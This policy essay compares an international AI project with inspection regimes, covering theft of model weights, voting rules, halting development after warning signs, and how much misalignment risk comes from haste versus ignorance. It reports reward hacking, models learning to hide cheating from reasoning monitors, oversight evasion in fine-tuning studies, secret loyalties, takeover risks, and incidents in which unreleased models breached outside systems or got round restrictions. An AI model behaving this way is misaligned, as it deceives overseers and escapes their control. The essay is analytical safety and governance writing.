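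Combining the projects would leave fewer security systems that could fail. If each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its model weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. For a single project with the same level of security, the chance would be 10 per cent, and the project would probably have more money and better help from intelligence agencies.

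But the single project's chance of theft might not stay at 10 per cent. Forethought points out that a single project would be a more attractive target and might provoke attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate companies combined. Its weights might also be worth more than any one company's, so each theft would do more damage.

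Forethought calls a merger's overall effect on security unclear. It expects a merger to be more likely to stop theft by criminals and weaker states, which may lack the means to break into a well-defended project, than theft by China, which has the means and would have a stronger motive. Governments could also improve security without a merger, by protecting several companies themselves or requiring each to meet a high standard. An international project would need unusually good protection, because people from many countries would work on it and some governments might try to recruit spies among them.

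### Who could misuse a jointly owned system

Misuse by outsiders would probably decline under international ownership, because criminals, terrorist groups and non-member states would have fewer places to steal models from. No company would need to sell its most capable system widely or publish its weights to win customers. But the project could not recall models that companies had already published, and its members would still have to keep people from using smaller systems for the same purposes.

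Joint ownership could also restrain a single member state that wanted to misuse the project's system, for example to sabotage a neighbour. Under Forethought's 2026 proposal for an international project, the nine founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The project would spread its data centres among the founders, with half the computing power in the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches.

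These measures protect stored weights better than a system already in use, because a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run. A government that seized a working data centre might be able to use the system at once, unless another founder shut it down in time. The other members might get far less than the year's warning that Lilienthal's board counted on for atomic plants.

The voting rules would only partly restrain the United States. It would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the other members could stop the United States from deploying a model. But the United States could also block any major decision, and the draft treaty counts enforcing the project's rules as a major decision. The United States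 could therefore veto its own punishment for breaking those rules. Baruch insisted in 1946 that no great power should have such a veto. Forethought gives the United States a majority because it doubts that the country would join on any other terms.

International ownership may increase the danger from the people who govern the project. Forethought worries that leaders with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to seize permanent power. They might also give the system a secret loyalty by having it trained to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. With only a single project, no competitor would have a comparable system to resist such a takeover, and fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty.

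The usual reply is that member governments would check one another. In its 2026 proposal, Forethought argues that each government would demand safeguards because it would fear domination by the others. It also expects few leaders of democracies to want dictatorship, so it considers a decision that needs many of them safer than one that needs a single president. The draft treaty would let members limit the AI system's loyalties so that it served no single country or person.

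This is a good answer to the fear that one member will take over, but it does much less to protect people from an agreement among the members. Two-thirds of the founders could agree, with American support, to use the system to coerce a country outside the project. They could also agree to let one another use it against their domestic opponents. The draft treaty's promise to respect other countries' sovereignty also rules out using AI to persecute people at home, but if several members broke that promise together, those governments would vote on whether to enforce it. Members also can't vote against a secret loyalty until somebody has found it.

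### What inspection could do instead

An inspection regime leaves rivals in place, so it has to make restraint worthwhile for each of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when this is possible. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen.

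If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest, without a government forcing them. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too, but a firm that expects restraint may hold back because racing would make its rival race.

That threat depends on the rival noticing the sprint. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months. The firm then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When the danger is moderate, a long enough delay in detection makes cheating worthwhile and the restraint collapses. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on systems before release. In their model, even perfectly accurate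 reports cannot produce restraint when the danger to the firms' own profits is too low. Governments would then have to use penalties to change the firms' incentives.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can increase risk, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a leader that discovers a close rival can respond only by taking more risk. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can use the same information to punish cheating. The effect of information also depends on how much luck decides the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

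The missile race of the 1950s shows both the value and the limits of better information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, against their own 40. An accurate count in 1958 might have eased American fears. But the United States kept building after it discovered its mistake and had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so fear of falling behind cannot explain the whole build-up.

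Inspectors would therefore need an agreed limit on the pace of development, and a penalty for exceeding it. If they only reported how the developers ranked, the one in second place might hurry to catch up. Governments could require an international body's approval before anyone trained a much more capable system, as Forethought suggests. They could also cut off trade with a state that went ahead without approval. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour strong enforcement, but they note that few people have worked out what penalties would be severe enough to deter a major power.

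To limit misuse, inspectors could test each company's defences against theft and check who has access to its most capable models, and they might also look for secret loyalties. They would have much more trouble monitoring how an intelligence agency uses a finished model, because the agency would probably refuse to let foreigners examine its operations. An international project has an advantage here if its own staff run the system, since they could see a member's request to attack a power grid and refuse it.

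Keeping several developers leaves rivals that could resist a takeover by one of them. Forethought proposes ways to stop the leading developer from gaining too much power, such as making it sell cheap access to systems close to its best. Regulators could also make it sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its most capable one. Such sales would make it harder for one company or government to dominate the rest, but they would also give thieves more places to steal a powerful model from. If most developers were in one country, its government might be able to take control of several at once.

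## Separating misalignment from haste and misalignment from ignorance

In the race model, enough care removes all risk, but a real developer might take all the time it wants, use every published method, and still build a misaligned system. How much international ownership could reduce the risk of misalignment therefore depends on how much of that risk comes from haste.

### How training produces unintended aims

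Developers usually build a frontier model in two stages. They first train it to predict enormous amounts of text. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called a reward. The model picks up whatever habits earned reward, and the developers have to infer those habits from its behaviour.

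Sometimes a system can earn reward without doing what the developer wanted, as when the programming system earned full marks by altering its tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is harder to prevent when whoever scores the work cannot tell good from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose confident answers pass human checks even though the model has the information to tell that they are wrong. If reviewers reward answers that convince them, training will favour convincing answers whether or not they are true.

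A model can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Suppose a developer trains a system never to delete security logs, and a supervisor is watching in every exercise where it could delete one. "Never delete logs" and "never delete logs while someone is watching" earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the first rule. Once the system works unsupervised, the developer finds out which rule it learned. Adding unsupervised exercises might fix this case, but someone would have to realise beforehand that supervision could matter, and a capable system might recognise that it is in an exercise.

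Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, plan against both problems. They would improve the scoring, partly by having AI systems help the reviewers, and then work out which situations the training has to cover. In case that fails, they would also limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does, as an employer might with an employee who could be a spy. Some of these measures are available now and mainly require time and money. Others depend on methods that researchers are still trying to develop for supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

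### Two parts of the risk

Misalignment from haste is the part of the risk that known precautions would remove if developers took the time. Misalignment from ignorance is the part that remains however careful the developer is, because no known method removes it. Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe from haste and *r* the chance of one from ignorance. The world is safe only if it escapes both. If the two are independent, the chance of escaping both is (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), and the total risk is

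1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*).

Nobody knows *r* or *q*, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose *r*, the risk of misalignment from ignorance, is 10 per cent, and *q*, the risk from haste, is 20 per cent when developers are racing. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. If international ownership ends the race and cuts *q* to 5 per cent, the total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. Further care can bring the total closer to 10 per cent but not below it, because care does not reduce *r*.

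The table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*, again with ownership cutting *q* from 20 to 5 per cent.

| Risk from ignorance (*r*) | Total risk in a race | Total risk under ownership | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.6% | 6.9% | 68% |
| 10% | 28% | 14.5% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% | 52.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 92% | 90.5% | 2% |

The same project, with the same improvement in care, removes two-thirds of the risk in the first row and almost none in the last. So two people can agree completely about how ownership would affect racing and still disagree about whether it would greatly reduce the risk of misalignment.

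Inspection could also reduce *q*. If inspectors could get it down to 10 per cent, the total risk with *r* at 10 per cent would be 19 per cent. Ownership would then reduce the total risk by 4.5 percentage points more than inspection would. A government should weigh that difference, rather than the full drop from 28 per cent, against the dangers of a monopoly.

The two parts may not be independent. At the extreme, haste might also cause a catastrophe in every case where ignorance would. The total in the main example would then start at 20 per cent instead of 28 and fall to 10 per cent under ownership. However much the two parts overlap, ownership cannot bring the total below *r*.

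### When time lowers the floor

So far *r* has stayed fixed, which is unrealistic over several years. It can fall if researchers use the time to find methods that work. Suppose an international project cuts *q* to 5 per cent and its research also halves *r* from 10 per cent to 5. The total falls to 9.75 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent that would remain with the old methods even if *q* were zero.

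*r* can also rise over time. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as a system's abilities further exceed its overseer's, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. An international project might reach a much more capable system early through larger training runs, like those Forethought proposes. If that raised *r* to 20 per cent, the total would be 24 per cent even with *q* at 5, and most of the benefit of ending the race would be lost.

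A new method protects only the developers who apply it. Once researchers discover how to prevent some kind of misalignment, that danger moves from *r* to *q*, because a developer in a hurry can now skip a precaution that didn't exist before. A company with three weeks until its next release may gain nothing from a discovery that takes three months to apply. Better research and less racing therefore make each other more valuable.

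Ownership is only one way to provide the time. If an inspection regime left *q* at 10 per cent but the many developers under it learned enough to bring *r* down to 5 per cent, the total would be 14.5 per cent, the same as for an international project with a *q* of 5 per cent that learned nothing new.

AI Futures' Plan A would delay AI development without requiring a single owner. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo argues that the delay would allow time to solve alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on an interview with him.

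The plans for using that time are much less developed than the plans for getting it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* repeats the original roadmap's warning that it is "a very rough draft" and resembles internal research notes. The roadmap is also written mainly for a responsible company whose lead is far shorter than a decade. Researchers can hardly schedule discoveries in advance, so the lack of a developed plan is no reason to refuse the time. But a treaty that secures ten years and leaves the research programme for later addresses *q* without ensuring a lower *r*.

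### Accidents in training

Recent accidents at two leading companies show how developers can produce unwanted behaviour unintentionally, and suggest which failures more care would prevent. Both accidents involved the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. If training penalises a model for reasoning about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. OpenAI researchers warned in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) that strong pressure of this kind can teach a model to hide its cheating.

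*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described how Google had applied such a penalty by accident. Google meant to discourage shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, the company analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, and reported the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

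Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The drop in those words was therefore a poor measure of whether the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that a reader of the reasoning would miss rose from about 11 to about 46.

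In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run, although the comparison rests on only two small runs. A more careful developer would probably have kept the cheating visible by hiding the reasoning from the scoring, but nothing in the result suggests that this would have stopped the cheating.

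Anthropic made a similar mistake more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the scoring in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in a much smaller part of its training.

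The post estimates that a few hours of work could have revealed the larger error, and that in a couple of weeks one person could have built a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training. The larger error affected 8 per cent of episodes, so an auditor who knew what to look for and checked 100 random episodes would have had a better than 99.9 per cent chance of finding it. But the smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same audit would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of catching it.

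A mistake that takes two weeks to prevent is part of the risk from haste, but racing may not fully explain it, because two weeks is a short time even for a company in a race. The post speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A large international laboratory could be just as badly organised. An inspector with the right to ask for 100 random episodes could have found the larger error without owning any part of the company.

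The harm done by the Anthropic errors is less certain. One reader objected that the scoring in the affected tasks probably ignored the reasoning, since it only had to check whether the model had finished the job. Another replied that a scoring model given a stated plan to cheat will naturally mark it down. The post includes a guess that the errors are not the main reason Claude models appear to write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. On this view, a model does not sharply separate its reasoning from its answers, so ordinary training on the answers also changes the reasoning, even if the developer avoids every such error.

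Developers can also miss a danger because nobody has invented the test for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which could help a model hide things from a monitor. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that nobody knew this at release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. Google could not have run that benchmark before release, even on a slower schedule.

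### Cheating that spreads

An unwanted habit matters more if it spreads from harmless situations to dangerous ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes further training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. After this training, successful cheating rose from 28 to 78 per cent on tasks where cheating would do serious harm.

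In a second test, the training examples involved no oversight, so the models never saw a supervisor being evaded. Cheating that required them to evade one still rose from 23 to 50 per cent. The larger model generalised this way more than the smaller one. Several other companies' models cheated without extra training. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, each cheated successfully on more than half of the tasks where cheating required both causing serious harm and evading oversight.

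The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, so the habit did not have to generalise far. The researchers also chose the cheating examples deliberately, whereas a company would try to remove them. Cheating learned through reinforcement learning has had less consistent effects. When researchers let open models learn to cheat on programming-contest problems, the models cheated reliably, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

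Even so, the experiment gives developers a reason to fix small cheats before they release a model, and a company in a race will be tempted to leave them in. More time would help with this, but it would help less with predicting how far a given habit will spread in the next, larger model, which nobody can do yet.

A cheating model's goal is also hard to identify. *Why do models task game*, from August 2026, finds that whether the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated depended on what it believed about oversight, its grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points. The paper concludes that such cheating is more than a crude habit. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, said that current models seem mostly to seek reward rather than plot towards a lasting goal.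 But a model with such a goal could behave the same way during a test.

A developer may be able to correct a reward-seeking model by improving the reward, but a model with a lasting goal of its own might behave as any reward required until it had a chance to pursue that goal. Until developers can tell these two kinds of model apart, they won't know how much of the danger a better reward would remove.

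Researchers are beginning to study the causes more precisely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If the measurements remain accurate at full scale, a developer could trace an unwanted trait to its source and change that part of the training, which could lower *r*. The work is at an early stage, and the researchers say that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

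### How hard is alignment?

Serious people put *r* almost anywhere between zero and one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that there is little scientific consensus on how difficult alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's statement that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the range of possible difficulty as a scale with five labelled levels, one of which compares alignment to the Apollo programme.

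The more hopeful view is that developers mostly know what to do. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic published an argument that existing techniques can adequately align early AGI, "at least under ideal circumstances", without any deep breakthrough. The techniques it names are training on human ratings and training a model to follow a written set of principles. A developer in a race doesn't have ideal circumstances, so if this argument is right, most of the risk comes from haste.

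*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who used to think that solving misalignment would require fundamental insights. He now thinks that developers could avoid much of the problem by doing about 40 known things, none of which seems very hard, but he has become much more pessimistic about whether companies will do them. The essay also cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety practices. The best company scored 35 per cent, and a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 per cent. These scores rate management, not the chance of a catastrophe, but they show that companies omit many practices that others already follow.

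*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) tries to estimate what more effort would achieve by comparing four levels of political support. Plan A has a strong international agreement and ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years for this work, and in Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for it. In Plan D only a small team in each company tries to reduce the risk, with limited computing power. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 7 per cent under Plan A and 45 per cent under Plan D. According to the CeSIA essay, he has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent.

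If Plan A removed all the haste and taught researchers nothing new, these revised figures would imply an *r* of 19 per cent and a *q* of about 32 per cent today. But ten years of research would presumably teach them something, so Greenblatt's estimates are consistent with a higher *r* today. The estimates are one person's judgement, and the jump from 7 to 19 per cent within a year suggests that evidence constrains them only loosely. They are also estimates of what a slowdown would achieve, and AI Futures' version of Plan A, which Greenblatt helped to write, keeps dozens of developers, so his figures offer no particular support for a single owner.

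Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the opposite view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will surpass human ability, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. They conclude that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, human extinction is the expected outcome. On this view *r* is close to one, so the last row of the table applies.

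Part of this disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind. Anthropic's argument concerns early AGI, while MIRI's concerns superintelligence. The CeSIA essay, despite its title, accepts that nobody knows how to robustly align a superintelligence. Someone could consistently believe that *r* is 2 per cent for the first systems that match human experts and 90 per cent for later systems.

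Those who hold both beliefs often hope that the first systems will do the research needed to align the later ones. This works only if the first systems are trustworthy and good enough at problems that people have failed to solve. Many sceptics think that any AI able to do the hardest parts of the research would already be too dangerous to rely on. An AI Futures author concedes that AI systems may not become competent enough for this handover by default, and that making them so may be very difficult.

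There are also views in between. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 per cent of the work and will not finish in time at the present rate. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and gaining extra time if possible. The evidence from the two companies' accidents fits a middle view better than either extreme. Developers fail to take cheap, well-known measures, which suggests that ignorance does not explain all of the risk. But the leading companies also have large safety teams and strong commercial reasons to want obedient products, and in December 2026 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), still stated that "Alignment is not solved".

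If the hopeful view is right, ownership could remove most of the risk of misalignment, but inspection could remove much of it too. An outside body can require and check a list of 40 known measures, provided that it can tell whether a developer has carried them out properly. The case for ownership would then rest on its advantages against races and misuse, and on whatever inspectors are likely to miss.

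If alignment resembles the Apollo programme, extra time helps more than it would on any other view, because people can learn much of what they still need to know. The design of the project then matters as much as who owns it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving each promising line of research its own team, since nobody knows which will succeed, and tracking whether the problem is proving easy or hard. It would be a good sign if methods against deception kept working as models grew, and a bad sign if cheating returned in each new generation.

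If MIRI is right, careful staff and international ownership would barely change the result of building a superintelligence with present methods. If a government gives equal odds to an *r* of 2 per cent and an *r* of 90 per cent, international ownership in the example lowers its average risk from 56.8 to 48.7 per cent. About nine-tenths of that improvement comes from the possibility that alignment is easy, while more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that it is hard. In the hard case, the project could prevent a catastrophe only by not building the system until someone found a better method. Its member governments would have to accept that decision after paying for the work.

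## Who could stop development after a warning sign?

A warning sign is a test result or incident suggesting that continuing development would be dangerous. Before it can lead to a halt, someone has to notice it and tell a person with the authority to stop the work. That person has to be able to accept the losses from stopping, and other developers have to stop too. A complete monopoly meets the last condition because it has no rivals, but it can still fail to meet any of the others.

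Getting someone to order a shutdown is harder than carrying it out. OpenAI can stop its research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

### Noticing the danger and passing it on

OpenAI had two warnings in the summer of 2026. First, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then tests suggested that another unreleased model, Astra, had become very good at hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in its safety rules. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after gathering the results over a few days.

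According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It has since added detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

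A company with a close rival has to consider whether stopping development would let the rival get ahead, and a monopoly does not. But separate companies can alert one another. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In a single project, the whole staff could hear of an incident at once, but if they missed it, no second developer could run into the same problem and report it.

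The people who notice a danger rarely have the power to stop the work. At OpenAI, a safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. These leaders also have schedules to keep, as would the leaders of an international project. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in 1986, managers overruled engineers who wanted to wait.

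In a design for an AGI project run by the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse tries to shorten the chain of command. Any member of the technical staff could have a duty officer halt a training run immediately. The officer would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board a few hours later. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The President could also order a halt, but only through the same officer, because the data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

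Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power, a cord that anyone on the line can pull to stop production. In an AI project, a saboteur could use this power too. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, but notes that this might be too slow if a dangerous system could act within hours. An hour-long false alarm does little harm, so letting staff stop work themselves seems better. This doesn't require a monopoly, since OpenAI or Anthropic could give their staff the same power now. But they might soon withdraw it if staff used it often while rivals kept working.

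### Whether a company can afford to stop

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned run. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size. The research delay probably hurt it more, since its rivals did not have to wait. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

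The episode counts against the claim that no company can stop alone, but the halt was short and partial. OpenAI announced Astra's release in its *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had strengthened its protections in the meantime, and outsiders can't easily tell how much competition influenced the release date.

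The company paused again that month, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), this followed several incidents, including one in which an agent got round its internet restrictions, reached a public chatbot service and caused a leak of users' images. OpenAI said the pause created a real competitive disadvantage.

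OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards for a model rated Critical during development as well as before release. But a clause headed "Marginal risk" lets the company lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

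Suppose OpenAI requires four separate protections and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with only one. OpenAI could then drop to two if it judged that this added little to the overall risk. It could not be the first to cut protections, so if every developer obeyed a clause like this, none would ever invoke it. But one careless developer could let all the others lower their standards.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

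The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
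- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a halt is hardest. In that case Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, though it says the situation has not yet arisen. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That could well happen, but every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them stops.

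Inspection could make these promises more effective. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation exists. Inspectors who examined every developer could tell Anthropic, and its commitment to match careful competitors would then apply whenever the inspectors found that all its competitors were careful. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers.

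A company can also rewrite a promise that only it enforces. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change to Anthropic's policy, points out that the company could always revise it. The essay also acknowledges that Anthropic is to blame for the impression that it had bound itself. In a comment on the essay, one reader recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Astra might have reached that level, and on 18 August it was still rewriting the framework.

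### Slowing down together

If each company will stop only when the others do, they need a way to stop together. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. A few days later Altman told his staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that he presented three proposals to employees in the autumn, and predicts that OpenAI will find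 it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

Some of the pressure comes from people who work with the unreleased systems. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Withholding a model would protect the public from misuse, but the company could still use it to build a more dangerous one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

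On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for frontier developers. They would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

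Anthropic is also slowing down a little on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too, though the longer period would apply only to much stronger models.

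Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. 凤凰网 notes that the proposal has less detail than Amodei's and does not mention government or explain how anyone would enforce the limits. Without enforcement, a laboratory that reached a limit would have to trust its rivals to stop there too. Amodei's law would address this problem among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones.

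Independent laboratories have paused risky research together before. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Although no accident had happened, they asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

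Stopping was easier for the biologists than it would be for AI companies. Their halt lasted about seven months and covered a short list of experiments, so they could get on with other work. Most of them depended on public grants, and anyone who broke the moratorium might have lost theirs. They competed fiercely for credit, but postponing an experiment until 1975 did not threaten anyone's company or country. The moratorium still had no effect on governments working in secret. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons organisation that later used genetic engineering.

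AI developers could copy parts of this by agreeing to postpone one kind of training run, such as the largest reinforcement learning runs, while continuing safety research and selling existing products. Governments or chip suppliers would have to take the place of the grant-giving agencies and penalize violations. The agreement still wouldn't bind any state that preferred to carry on, as the Soviet Union did.

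### How a monopoly would vote

Under a monopoly, whether development stops depends on a single decision. If five laboratories receive the same warning and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping, there is only a 59 per cent chance that all five stop. A monopoly with an 80 per cent chance of stopping would be more likely to halt development. Its chance of stopping depends partly on its voting rules.

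Forethought's proposed project would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes and require a two-thirds majority for major decisions, which do not include continuing or halting a training run. The United States could therefore halt training alone, or continue it against the wishes of every other member.

A two-thirds rule for training would change this, but the effect would depend on what happens when neither side has enough votes. The table assumes that the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, the other members have 48 per cent and vote together, and everyone votes.

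| Rule for training | US wants to continue, others want to stop | US wants to stop, others want to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Continues unless a majority votes to stop | Continues | Stops |
| Stops unless a majority votes to continue | Continues | Stops |
| Continues unless two-thirds vote to stop | Continues | Continues |
| Stops unless two-thirds vote to continue | Stops | Stops |

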